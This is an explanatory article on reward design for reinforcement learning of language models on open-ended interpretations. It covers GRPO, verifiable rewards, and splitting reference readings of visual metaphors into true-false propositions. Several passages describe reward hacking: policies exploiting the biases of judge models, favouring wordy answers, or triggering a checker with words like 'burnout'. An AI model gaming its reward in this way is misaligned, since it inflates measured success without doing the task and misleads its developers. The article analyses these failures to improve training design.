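# Splitting open-ended interpretations into true-false propositions to reward reinforcement learning

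## Why open-ended answers are hard to reward, and the idea of true-false propositions

In reinforcement learning, a computer model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use it after the model has learned to write from a large amount of text. It has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a short program can check whether an answer is right. Nobody has such a program for judging what a picture means or how good an essay is. One remedy is to split an interpretation that people wrote or approved into short statements that are each true or false, and compute the score from yes-or-no verdicts on those statements.

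### How the training works

The model being trained is called the policy. It generates words partly at random, so its answers to the same task vary. Each answer sampled during training is called a rollout, and the number assigned to it is its reward.

A reward means little on its own, since 0.6 may be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model, often about as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect. Shao, Wang and colleagues did away with that second model in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. GRPO samples several rollouts for the same task and compares them with each other. If a group of $G$ rollouts earns the rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, then rollout $i$ gets the advantage

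$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean. A positive advantage makes the words of that rollout more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used groups of 16 to train the model that made the method popular. (The full algorithm also limits how far a single update can move the policy, which makes no difference to what follows.)

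Suppose a model produces eight rollouts for a sum, and the two right answers get a reward of 1 while the six wrong ones get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Mroueh (2025) gives the general form in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. For a success rate $p$, a success has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a failure has $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, so the rarer outcome always has the larger advantage in absolute value.

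Now suppose all eight are wrong. Every reward equals the mean, every numerator is zero, and the group leaves the policy where it was. (The denominator is zero as well; implementations add a tiny constant to it or simply set the result to zero.) Eight right answers have the same effect. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $G$ succeed with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, so a group carries no signal with probability

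$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

With groups of eight, the chance of getting no signal is under 1% when the policy succeeds half the time, and 66% when it succeeds one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to a model's measured success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give no signal, and with groups of 64, 17% still would.

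The average success rate underestimates how many groups give no signal, because models solve many real tasks either almost always or almost never. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, trained a model that solved about a quarter of its problems at the start. If every problem had a 25% chance of being solved, 32% of groups of four rollouts would give no signal. In the 800 groups they logged, the actual share was 69%, mostly groups in which every rollout failed. Yu, Zhang and colleagues, in *DAPO* (2025), discard groups without signal and sample other tasks until the batch is full. This keeps the updates useful, but a task that the policy never solves still contributes nothing.

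### Rewards that a program can check

A fixed rule computes a verifiable reward, without using a model to judge the answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of what goes wrong with such rules, traces the phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to Tülu 3, an open training recipe. In mathematics, the policy has to put its final answer in an agreed place, such as a box, and a program compares it with the stored answer. In programming, a program runs the policy's code against a set of tests. A rule can also check format, such as whether the reasoning sits between the right markers.

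Scoring answers with a program has practical advantages. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of this kind of training, points out that a program returns the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and is hard to game as long as passing the check is the same as doing the task. Guo and colleagues chose not to use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them in large training runs.

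A fixed rule can still give the wrong reward. A program that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the stored answer is "1/2". Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four set-ups of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the stored answer. Some stored answers are also wrong. So a reward can be "verifiable", meaning that anyone can recompute it and get the same number, and still be incorrect.

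Such rules cover fewer questions than one might expect, even on exams. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, found that only 60.3% of the mathematics problems in their collection and 45.4% of questions across many college subjects had a single numerical answer that a rule could check. The written reference answers in their mathematics tests averaged between 34 and 54 words, depending on school level, compared with about one word in GSM8K and MATH, two standard sets of mathematics problems. They therefore used a language model to judge whether the policy's answer agrees with the reference answer, which means that a model's judgment is already part of the reward for questions that do have correct answers.

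### An interpretation has no answer key

*MetaphorStar* (Zhang, Niu and Li, 2026), a project that trains models to understand metaphorical images, lists a wilted plant on an office desk among the visual metaphors of daily life. Suppose the people preparing a training set decide that the plant stands for a worker exhausted by overwork. This reading is the reference interpretation, the answer written or approved by people that serves as the standard.

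Comparing the text of an open-ended answer with a reference answer fails as a way to judge it. "Whoever sits here is burning out" is a good answer but shares almost no words with the reference. "An exhausted worker forgot to water the plant" misses the metaphor, even though it shares most of the important words. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE have the same problem because they count overlapping runs of words. Wolfe notes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that several studies found such measures agree poorly with human preferences.

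An answer can also be partly right. One rollout is right that the plant stands for a person but wrong that it wilts from loneliness. Another is right about the overwork but wrong that the plant is a real one that nobody had time to water. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) treats this as the central difficulty of open-ended tasks, where several quite different answers can be valid and a single answer can meet some parts of a request and fail others. The reference interpretation does not settle which of the two rollouts is better.

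The reference is also open to dispute, unlike the answer to a sum. A viewer could reasonably take the plant to represent a company in decline. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) describes the true objective in tasks such as creative writing as a hidden quality for which no verifier exists, and interpreting the plant fits that description well.

### One score for the whole answer

The usual substitute is a holistic judge, a model that gives a whole answer one overall score or verdict. It may be a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, or a general language model prompted to grade. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses two prompted judges as baselines. Both score an answer from 1 to 10, and a program rescales the score to between 0 and 1. One judge sees only the question and the answer, while the other also sees a reference answer. In the plant example,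 the second judge would read the overwork interpretation and the rollout, then return a score such as 7.

Such a judge can handle paraphrase, so it will accept "burning out". But the reward then depends on the judge's opinion, which has known biases. Wolfe notes that a judge may favour longer answers, answers it generated itself, or certain scores on its scale. When Zhang and colleagues graded interpretations of images, their judge rated wordy answers as thorough even when they contradicted themselves. Policies learn to exploit such biases. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without the improvement it was meant to measure. Guo and colleagues used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in their final training stage, because they found that longer exposure may lead to reward hacking.

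GRPO's normalization makes the problem worse. If a judge gives nearly every answer a 7, most groups tie and carry no signal. If three rollouts get a 7 and the fourth gets an 8, dividing by the standard deviation turns that one-point difference into advantages of +1.73 for the 8 and −0.58 for each 7, the same as if one rollout had gotten a sum right and the other three had gotten it wrong. The advantages don't depend on whether the 8 went to a better reading or just a longer paragraph. A 7 also doesn't show what an answer missed, so the rollout that blamed loneliness and the one that took the plant literally can both get it.

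### Smaller questions

The alternative is to ask the judging model, or the policy itself, a narrower question. A proposition is a short statement about one point of an interpretation that someone can mark true or false, such as "the plant represents a person". Some papers use the words criterion, rubric item or checklist item for much the same thing. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of grading schemes for language models, describes three levels of grading. The coarsest is a single overall judgement, and the middle level grades dimensions such as accuracy and clarity separately. Propositions belong to the finest level, where the evaluator decides whether something is true rather than how much.

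A question such as "does this answer blame overwork?" is meant to leave a grader less room for personal taste or a preference for long paragraphs than a request for a mark out of ten. A reward that adds up several verdicts can also take more values than a single right-or-wrong verdict, so there should be fewer groups in which every answer gets the same reward.

Propositions can enter the training in two ways, and the difference between them matters a good deal for what "verifiable" means.

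In **labelling**, the policy itself receives a picture and a set of propositions, some deliberately false, and marks each one T or F. A program compares these answers with stored labels. Zhang and colleagues trained MetaphorStar this way. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote the propositions and their labels from a description of each picture and its reference interpretation, and people then checked them.

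During training, the policy's labels can be checked with a string match, so the reward is as verifiable as it is for a sum with a stored answer. But the stored labels themselves depend on opinions. If the stored label for "the plant suggests a company in decline" is F, a policy that marks it T will lose reward every time, and nothing in the training run can reveal that the label was debatable. Wrong labels are fairly common even in technical material. Gupta and Joshi report that they affect about 20% of PRM800K, a set of human judgements on the steps of mathematical solutions. Labels for readings of pictures are probably not much more accurate. Labelling also requires less of the policy than interpretation does, since someone else has already put the overwork reading into words.

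**Checking.** Here the policy writes its interpretation in free text, as a person asking about the picture would want. A second model, the checker, then decides proposition by proposition whether the answer satisfies it. (Many papers use "verifier" for this model.) A fixed formula turns the verdicts into a reward. Gunjal and colleagues attach $k$ criteria to each task, with weights $w_1, \ldots, w_k$, and write the checker's verdict on criterion $j$ as $c_j$, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. One of their rewards is the weighted share of criteria that the answer satisfies:

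$$r = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

They observe that an ordinary verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion, where $c_1$ is a match against the known answer. The algebra is correct, but it omits the most important difference here. Once $c_j$ is a language model's reply, only the weighted sum is still verifiable, in that anyone can recompute it and get the same total. If the rollout reads "this desk has seen better days", a different checker, or the same one on a second run, may well give a different answer about whether that mentions a worker.

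The two forms also produce different kinds of error. A wrong label on a true-false proposition stays the same whatever the policy writes, while a wrong verdict on an open-ended answer can depend on the wording, which the policy controls. A checker that accepts any answer containing "burnout" might make few mistakes at the start of training and many once the policy has learned to use the word. In the 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, the kind of error mattered more than the error rate. Random errors mostly slowed learning, but mistaken approvals that the policy could learn to trigger sometimes stalled training or made it collapse, in some cases from a low initial error rate.

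## Turning a reference interpretation into true-false propositions

Labelling and checking both start from a list of propositions, so errors in that list affect the reward in either case. Usually a language model writes the list and people check it. The rules for making the list come mostly from work on grading summaries, checking facts and describing images, and some work poorly for interpretations.

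### Earlier uses of the idea

Researchers split texts into small units long before they used such units to train models. In the Pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau published in 2004, annotators read several human summaries of the same source and pick out "content units", each no longer than a clause. A unit's weight is the number of human summaries that contain it. A new summary's score is the total weight of its units divided by the highest total possible for a summary with that many units. The weights measure how much people agree on what is worth including. Such weights would be useful for interpretations too, but calculating them requires several people's readings of each picture, and data sets such as MetaphorStar's have only one.

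Min, Krishna and colleagues applied a similar idea to accuracy in *FActScore* (2023). A language model splits a long text, such as a biography, into short sentences with one piece of information each, and the score is the share of these sentences that a trusted source supports. The Davidsonian Scene Graph (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) checks generated images by turning the request for an image into yes-or-no questions and recording which questions depend on others. If the image has no motorcycle, the program skips the question of whether the motorcycle is blue.

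*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) builds part of a reinforcement-learning reward from propositions about a chatbot's reply, for instance that it contains an apology or passes judgement on the user. A language model estimates how likely each proposition is to be true, and a weighted sum of the estimates goes into the reward. The same short list can be used for thousands of replies, whereas interpretations need a new list for every picture, so the makers of such data sets have a model write the lists.

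### What the writing model receives

Zhang and colleagues published MetaphorStar in February 2026. They took their pictures from II-Bench, an existing test of whether models grasp what an image implies, which contains illustrations, memes, comics, posters, logos and paintings. They gave GPT-4.1 each picture's description and reference meaning and asked it to write roughly five to ten statements labelled true or false. According to the project page, experts had validated the meanings, and the model also saw example statements written by people. This produced 14,099 statements for 1,434 images, or almost ten per image.

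Three principles guided the writing of the statements. Each statement should bear on the central metaphor. The set should test what is plainly visible, so a model cannot do well by guessing at meanings alone. The statements should vary in difficulty, with false ones that sound plausible and true ones that have clear support in the picture or its context.

Because the description and the meaning are both text, GPT-4.1 is less likely to substitute its own reading of the picture. But it has no basis for writing propositions about details the description leaves out, and a mistake in the description leads to a wrong label unless a person notices it.

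*Blending Concepts* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave its writing model more structure by having it fill in a form before writing any questions. The model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed a form for each of 1,500 visual metaphors, as part of building a test for image generators. The form has fields for what the picture is about, what it is compared with, how the picture combines the two, what the message is, and which elements of one correspond to which elements of the other. For the office plant, the first four fields would contain an office worker, a wilted plant, "replacement" (the worker is absent and the viewer has to infer them), and the harm that overwork does. In the last, the drooping leaves might correspond to lost energy. The model then wrote 9,594 multiple-choice questions from these forms, about six per picture. The same form would work for true-false propositions, and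 a writer who has to fill in every field is less likely to leave out part of the interpretation.

### One claim per statement

Suppose the writing model receives this description of the office picture: "A potted plant with brown, drooping leaves stands on an office desk, next to a tall stack of folders. The chair behind the desk is empty." The reference interpretation is: "It stands for an office worker, and its wilting shows what overwork does to them. The tone is sombre."

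Pronouns must be replaced first, because a policy or a checker may see a proposition without its neighbours, and "it stands for an office worker" could then be about the chair. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits models' answers about videos to check the evidence for each claim. It replaces pronouns in a separate step before splitting, and allows the model to use only what the text has already established. If a man enters in one sentence and a doctor sits down in the next, the man in the first sentence stays "a man". For a picture, the same rule stops the writing model from turning "a potted plant" into "the exhausted worker's plant", which would add interpretation to a visible fact.

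Their prompt also has the model delete phrases such as "the video shows", which add nothing to a description. But if the model applied this rule to "the picture suggests that a worker is exhausted", it would produce "a worker is exhausted", even though there is no worker in the picture. A proposition about a symbol therefore has to keep its "suggests" or "represents".

Next the model cuts each sentence into single claims. Prompts for splitting captions into such claims differ on where to cut. Jain, Barkur and colleagues (2026), in *A Glance Is All You Need*, print the prompts they used for two earlier captioning methods, CapMAS and FeedQuill. The CapMAS prompt splits "He is tall, thin, and pale" into three propositions. The FeedQuill prompt requires 5 to 15 propositions per caption, each with one subject and one predicate in at most 12 words, but keeps closely linked facts such as "red car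 on the left" in one proposition. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, keep more together. They leave "white and black dog" whole because "the dog is white" and "the dog is black" would contradict each other. They also leave "large and round eyes" whole, although splitting it would not create a contradiction.

*EvoTrustRAG* (2026), which is about checking answers against retrieved documents, has a rule that seems to settle most of these cases. It prompts the model to split a conjunction whenever one part could get a different verdict from the other. "The plant represents a worker exhausted by overwork" should therefore be split, since someone could be right about the worker and wrong about the cause of the exhaustion. The proposition about the dog can arguably stay whole, because "the dog is white" has no clear verdict by itself. The prompt also includes an instruction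 to preserve negation, because losing a "not" reverses the label.

The office picture now yields four true propositions. "The plant on the desk is wilted" comes from the description. The other three come from the interpretation: "The wilted plant represents an office worker", "The plant's wilting represents the effects of overwork" and "The tone of the picture is sombre." The longest has eight words, so all four would fit within a 12-word limit.

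FeedQuill's ban on vague or subjective claims, though, would remove the proposition about tone and probably both propositions about the symbol. Its prompt gives "the scene looks peaceful" as an example of what to leave out. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does keep such claims. "Emotion & Atmosphere" is one of its ten claim types, with a weight of 0.8. Actions and interactions get the highest weight, 1.8, because long video captions most often leave them out. Hu and colleagues have four types and give visual details such as colour a weight of 2.0, against 1.0 for the objects themselves.

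Neither scheme has a type for symbols. Under Hu and colleagues' weights, the leaves' brown color would count twice as much as the plant's presence, and overwork wouldn't naturally fit any type. A developer adapting the idea to interpretations would probably give claims about meaning the largest weight, but would have to choose the number by judgement. Gao and colleagues chose their weights for captions in much the same way, using knowledge of the field without systematically searching for better ones.

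The last problem is duplicate propositions. Hu and colleagues use a program to delete claims that match when capitalization and spacing are ignored, but this misses paraphrases, which are harder to catch. Gao and colleagues' prompt forbids repetition, yet its worked example splits a description of a city at night into 11 facts, two of which are that there is traffic on the roads and that vehicles are moving along the roads. For the office picture, "the plant is wilted" and "the plant's leaves droop" would overlap in the same way, and a policy that mentioned the state of the leaves would get credit twice.

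### Writing the false statements

If every statement were true, a policy could get every label right by marking everything T. The list therefore also needs false statements, and these must be believable, or the policy can reject them without looking at the picture.

One way to write false propositions is to change a single element of a true one. Replacing overwork with loneliness gives "The plant's wilting represents the effects of loneliness." Another way is to use a mistake that a hasty viewer would make. A policy that jumps straight to the meaning may wrongly infer that the picture shows a worker, so "A person is sitting at the desk" is a good false proposition about what is visible. These two bring the list to six propositions.

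| | Proposition | What it tests | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The plant on the desk is wilted. | visible fact | T |
| 2 | A person is sitting at the desk. | visible fact | F |
| 3 | The wilted plant represents an office worker. | symbol | T |
| 4 | The plant's wilting represents the effects of overwork. | symbol | T |
| 5 | The plant's wilting represents the effects of loneliness. | symbol | F |
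| 6 | The tone of the picture is sombre. | tone | T |

An unsupported statement is not necessarily false. For example, "The worker has been with the company for years" is neither true nor false of this picture. *EvoTrustRAG* has a separate label for claims that the evidence does not settle, and the multiple-choice questions in *Blending Concepts* include the option "cannot be determined". Here the only labels are T and F, so the writing model has to leave such statements out.

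Rival interpretations, such as the company in decline, are more problematic because only the reference interpretation makes them false. Proposition 5 has this problem to a lesser degree. The stack of folders suggests overwork, but the empty chair gives loneliness some support, which is partly why the statement is tempting. In general, the more tempting a false interpretation is, the more likely a careful viewer could defend it. This is mostly not true of propositions about visible facts, such as Proposition 2, which is tempting but plainly false.

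### Balancing true and false

If a share $t$ of the stored labels is T, a policy that always answers T will be right on that share of the propositions. For the six propositions above, that share is 67%. Equal numbers of true and false propositions would lower it to 50%.

The balance between true and false propositions should hold over the whole data set, but the number of false ones should vary from picture to picture. Six propositions can have $2^6 = 64$ different sets of labels. If a policy learns that exactly two are always false, only $\binom{6}{2} = 15$ remain, and it can work out some answers by elimination.

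It should also hold within each kind of statement. If all the statements about visible facts were true and all the false statements were about meaning, a policy could score well just by recognizing the kind of statement. Wording can also reveal the labels. A writing model might use "only" or "never" mostly in false statements, and a pair like propositions 4 and 5, which differ in one word, suggests that at least one of them is false. A simple test is to give a model the statements without the pictures and see how far it beats the score for always choosing the more common label. Zhang and colleagues do not report what share of their 14,099 statements is true.

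### What people check

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) instructs reviewers to judge whether each extracted fact is complete and faithful to its source sentence. They then judge whether the whole set captures everything essential and whether any fact repeats another. The six propositions about the office picture would pass on faithfulness and repetition but not on coverage, because they leave out the stack of folders, the main visible evidence for overwork. A reviewer who checked each proposition only on its own would miss this omission.

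This kind of review would take nearly 100 hours for a data set the size of MetaphorStar's, at the pace of Wan and colleagues' project. Two annotators in that project corrected facts that Gemini 3 Pro had drafted, spending an average of 35.7 seconds per sentence and another 48.2 seconds settling disagreements. With about 3.4 facts per sentence, that is roughly 25 seconds per fact.

People also disagree, even about literal claims. Annotators judging whether each fact described something verifiable in the video agreed 73.7% of the time, and Wan and colleagues kept every fact that at least one annotator had accepted. People probably disagree more about symbols and tone. It would be sensible to have a second person label each proposition without seeing the stored label, and to drop those on which the two labels differ.

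For their metaphor test, Chen and colleagues trained three annotators in the theory of visual metaphor and had them check each other's decisions. The annotators also removed pictures whose metaphor was ambiguous. That must have made the labels more reliable, but it also excluded the hardest cases for any reward of this kind, the pictures on which reasonable people differ.

Zhang and colleagues do not report how many errors their own manual check found. They divided the checked material as follows.

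| Set | Images | Statements | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFQ-Data-Full | 1,384 | 13,607 | training |
| TFQ-Data-Lite | 100 | 984 | quick training, on a hand-picked part of TFQ-Data-Full |
| TFQ-Bench-Full | 1,434 | 14,099 | testing, on the entire collection |
| TFQ-Bench-Lite | 50 | 492 | testing, on images held out of training |

Only TFQ-Bench-Lite is a fair test for a model trained on these data. TFQ-Bench-Full includes every training image, so a high score on it could reflect memorization. The project page describes the evaluation sets as disjoint from the training data, but this is true only of TFQ-Bench-Lite.

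The image count is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues give 1,434 throughout, but their breakdowns by subject and by mood each add up to 1,222. The larger figure may be the number of multiple-choice questions in II-Bench, where a picture can have more than one question. If so, some pictures are in the collection more than once, and the same picture could be on both sides of the split unless someone checked for repeats.

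### Faulty propositions and their effects

The most common advice in these prompts is to avoid putting two claims in one statement, and the office picture shows why. Suppose the list contained "The plant represents a worker worn down by loneliness", labelled F. A policy that identified the worker but missed the cause would mark it T and lose the reward, with no sign of which half was wrong. The same problem arises when an answer is checked against "The plant represents a worker exhausted by overwork." An answer that gives loneliness as the cause would fail, as would one that doesn't treat the plant as a symbol at all.

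Trivial statements do little harm. Nearly every rollout will satisfy "The picture contains a plant." In GRPO, adding the same amount to every reward in a group doesn't change the standard deviation or each reward's distance from the mean, so the advantages stay the same. The statement wastes a little computation and inflates the average score.

Irrelevant statements are worse, because rollouts differ on them by chance. Suppose the list includes "The folders are blue", and only one of four rollouts with the same interpretation mentions the colour. That rollout gets a slightly higher reward, and GRPO's normalization magnifies the difference, as it does when a holistic judge gives one 8 among several 7s.

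A missing proposition has the opposite effect. If the list had nothing about the cause of the wilting, a rollout that gave overwork as the cause and one that gave loneliness could get the same reward, and training would not push the policy toward the better reading.

### How accurately models split text

Wan and colleagues measured how well models reproduce the facts that their annotators settled on, using 635 sentences. For each fact $a$ in the model's list $A$, a program finds the most similar fact $b$ in the annotators' list $B$. The similarity $s(a,b)$ depends on the share of words that the two have in common. Averaging these best matches gives a precision $P$, and doing the same from the annotators' side gives a recall $R$:

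$$P = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \max_{b \in B} s(a,b), \qquad R = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} \max_{a \in A} s(a,b), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with an F1 of 81.8 out of 100, when it replaced the pronouns first and then split one sentence at a time. It scored 79.8 without the pronoun step and 78.8 when it did both jobs at once. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 dropped further when it combined them, from 81.2 to 73.0. The annotators had started from Gemini 3 Pro's drafts, which could favour that model, but the advantage is probably small because GPT-5.2 came within a point of it.

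F1 measures word overlap, so a score of 81.8 does not mean that 18% of the facts were wrong. It penalises harmless paraphrases and can miss serious errors. Propositions 4 and 5 above share seven of their eight words, so their similarity is about 0.88 even though one is true and the other false. A model that wrote "loneliness" instead of "overwork" would therefore score only slightly lower.

*ReqGenX* (2026) separates the kinds of error more clearly, though it uses software requirements documents, not interpretations. It found that models seldom invented content but fairly often left some out. In most of its tests, fewer than 3% of the extracted statements lacked support in the source, and more than 90% passed a check for containing a single claim. The statements captured 88.8% to 93.5% of the source on the collection with the best coverage, and 75.6% to 87.2% on the next best.

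*DecMetrics* (2025), which proposes automatic scores for splitting, observes that researchers have paid little attention to the quality of the resulting claims, and cites work showing that the outcome of a fact-check depends on how the text was split. If splitting interpretations is like splitting requirements documents, a reviewer should spend less time looking for invented claims and more time checking the finished list against the reference interpretation for omissions.

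## What is lost when an interpretation is split

Propositions taken from an interpretation can each be correct and still not convey the interpretation as a whole. Zhang and colleagues rank true-false questions above open questions for verifiability, arguing that true-false questions have definite answers and avoid "subjective ambiguity". Their argument holds only if a picture has one correct interpretation, every statement about it is plainly true or false, and getting all the statements right amounts to understanding the picture. For many pictures, at least one of these conditions is not met.

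### True parts, wrong story

In the reference interpretation of the office picture, the work exhausted the worker. Suppose the writing model splits this interpretation as finely as it can, into "the wilted plant represents an office worker", "the wilting represents exhaustion" and "the stack of folders represents a heavy workload". A rollout that reads "The plant is a worker with no energy left, so the work has piled up" would satisfy all three propositions even though it reverses cause and effect.

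Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test from errors like this one. They took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, had a language model split each into events, shuffled the events, and had the model write a new summary in the shuffled order. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and Amy then goes out with John. The false version puts the outing with John first, so it seems to provoke the violence, even though every event in it happened.

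A good evaluator should score a true summary above a false one, which guessing does 50% of the time. FActScore, which checks each fact separately, did so 50.5% of the time using GPT-4o mini. The same model reached 64.2% when it scored the whole text at once. Zheng and colleagues added a check on the order of events to the fact-by-fact method, which raised the result to 65.3%, recovering what splitting had lost but adding little beyond that. They tested the method for grading, not as a training reward.

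Order is also an easy relation to add. But the parts of an interpretation can also be linked by cause, contrast or irony, and ten propositions form 45 pairs, so the model that writes the propositions has to select which links to state. Adding "The workload caused the exhaustion" would identify the error in the rollout that reversed the two. The earlier proposition "The plant's wilting represents the effects of overwork" already includes the cause, which is a good reason not to split it further.

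Splitting can also make verdicts less accurate. In *Atomic Visual Entailment*, Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds (2026) gave models a photograph and a sentence and asked whether the photograph supports the sentence, contradicts it or leaves it open. In one method, the model judged each claim in the sentence alone, and a program combined the verdicts. The sentence counted as supported only if every claim was supported, and as contradicted if any claim was contradicted. Compared with judging whole sentences, this method corrected 468 of the 17,901 test verdicts but made 644 correct ones wrong. It was less accurate than the other methods on sentences with two or more claims. The loss disappeared when the model saw the same claims together as parts of one sentence. The best accuracy was then 75.7%, compared with 75.4% for whole sentences.

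Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, found the same pattern with text instead of photographs. For all six models they tried, combining separate verdicts by rule was 2.3 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than judging the whole sentence.

Some of this loss comes from the combining rule. If each of five verdicts is independently right 95% of the time, all five are right only 77% of the time. Partial credit reduces the effect of an error, because one wrong verdict among five equally weighted propositions shifts the reward by only a fifth. But it doesn't restore the missing context, which Vethiappan and colleagues give as the other cause. Both studies used short, literal sentences and neither trained a policy, so their evidence is indirect, but it suggests showing a checker the whole list at once.

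Partial credit can be high even when the interpretation has failed. In *M$^3$R-Bench*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a picture with text contains a metaphor, what the metaphor is about, what it compares that thing to, and whether the sentiment is positive, neutral or negative. The test used 1,000 deliberately hard cases on which five models had failed to agree. GPT-5.5 got the sentiment right in 75.7% of cases but all four answers right in only 18.4%. In one typical failure, a model noticed the metaphor and its sentiment but gave general themes such as environmental protection instead of the actual comparison of a solar farm to a flowing river.

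One reply is to add a proposition about the whole, such as "The picture warns that overwork wears people down", and give it a large weight. This brings back some of the room for opinion that splitting was meant to remove. Some evidence supports judging both the whole and its parts, though. In Vethiappan and colleagues' test, whole-sentence and split-claim verdicts were about equally accurate but differed in 2,367 cases. A small classifier trained on labelled examples to combine twelve such verdicts reached 80.3%, compared with 76.5% for the best single method.

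### Propositions that depend on each other

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, did test a remedy in GRPO training. Their method records which criteria presuppose others. The checker gives criterion $i$ a score $p_i$ between 0 and 1, and a program then lowers the score if something it depends on is missing:

$$q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \big(q_j + (1-q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

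Here $j$ runs over the criteria that $i$ depends on, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of $i$'s credit that remains if $j$ fails. Lv and colleagues set it to 0.6 for a weak dependency, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if $i$ applies only when $j$ holds.

A rollout might describe a real plant that nobody waters because everyone is overworked. A lenient checker might give 0.9 to "The plant's wilting represents the effects of overwork" but only 0.1 to "The wilted plant represents an office worker". If the proposition about the cause depends strongly on the one about the symbol, the 0.9 drops to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25.

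Across medical, writing and legal tasks, a policy trained with these adjusted scores averaged 72.6, against 66.4 with a plain weighted sum. A stricter version, in which a failed criterion cancels everything that depends on it, averaged only 64.0. Lv and colleagues think the stricter version did worse because it discards valid credit whenever the checker makes a mistake.

Simply writing the condition into the wording of each criterion produced a little over half of the gain. This is easy to do, but it goes against the usual advice to put only one claim in a statement. Neither version would catch the rollout that reversed cause and effect, because that rollout contains all the parts, and dependencies reduce credit only when a part is missing.

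### Rival readings

A sound interpretation can also get a lower reward because it differs from the reference. Suppose a rollout reads, "This sombre picture shows a company in decline. The plant is wilting, work is piling up, and nobody is left to do it." The interpretation explains the empty chair well. It satisfies two of the four true propositions in the earlier list, those about the wilted plant and the tone, but fails the two about the worker, so it gets a reward of 0.5. If the other three rollouts in its group match the reference interpretation and get 1, their advantage is +0.58 and its advantage is −1.73, the same as a mistaken interpretation with a reward of 0.5 would get.

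Trained people working from written rules do diverge like this. In Jiang and colleagues' project, three annotators independently labelled 200 metaphorical pictures from outside the hard set. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.71 on what the metaphor is about, 0.68 on what it is compared to and 0.64 on the complete answer. A senior annotator had to settle 307 of the 1,000 hard cases. Some of these differences must be slips, or labels that were more or less specific, so not every difference is a rival reading.

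Untrained readers have more freedom in how they interpret a story. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, collected 588 morals for 14 stories from readers in 14 languages. A program that compares meanings gave two morals for the same story an average similarity of 0.42 when the readers used different languages, and only 0.011 more when they shared one. So most of the variation was between individuals, not between cultures. Wu and Piper give the example of the fable of the ant and the grasshopper, which can teach that hard work pays off or that those with plenty should share.

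Viewers of a painting can divide in the same way, on a smaller scale. *Supporting a Crowd-powered Accessible Online Art Gallery for People with Visual Impairments* (2021) reports that six participants took the message of *Guernica*, Picasso's painting of a bombed town, to be misery and despair, while three felt hope. One of the three pointed to a light and a candle in the painting, which is the kind of visible support a good interpretation should have.

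In their prompt for writing criteria, Gunjal and colleagues tell the model that the reference answer is "not necessarily exhaustive", but they leave it to work out what else might be acceptable. A more thorough approach is to collect several reference interpretations, write a separate list of criteria for each, and reward the answer according to the list it satisfies best. If $r_m$ is the weighted share of the criteria in list $m$ that the answer satisfies, the reward is $r = \max_m r_m$.

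Each reading needs its own list of propositions. If the lists were pooled, no coherent answer could satisfy every proposition, and an answer that muddled the worker and company readings might outscore either one. However, separate lists give a wrong answer more chances to score well by luck.

This rule appears to be untested as a training reward for interpretations. Lv and colleagues say their dependencies do not cover alternative or mutually exclusive criteria. *ConRub-Med* (2026), which trains models to answer medical questions, has several models write criteria but keeps those on which they agree. Two medical experts found these more clinically relevant than criteria from a single model. For pictures, the same procedure would probably keep the most common reading and delete the others. Asking models for extra readings may not help much, since Wu and Piper found that the morals models gave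 varied less across languages than those people gave, and drew on a narrower set of values.

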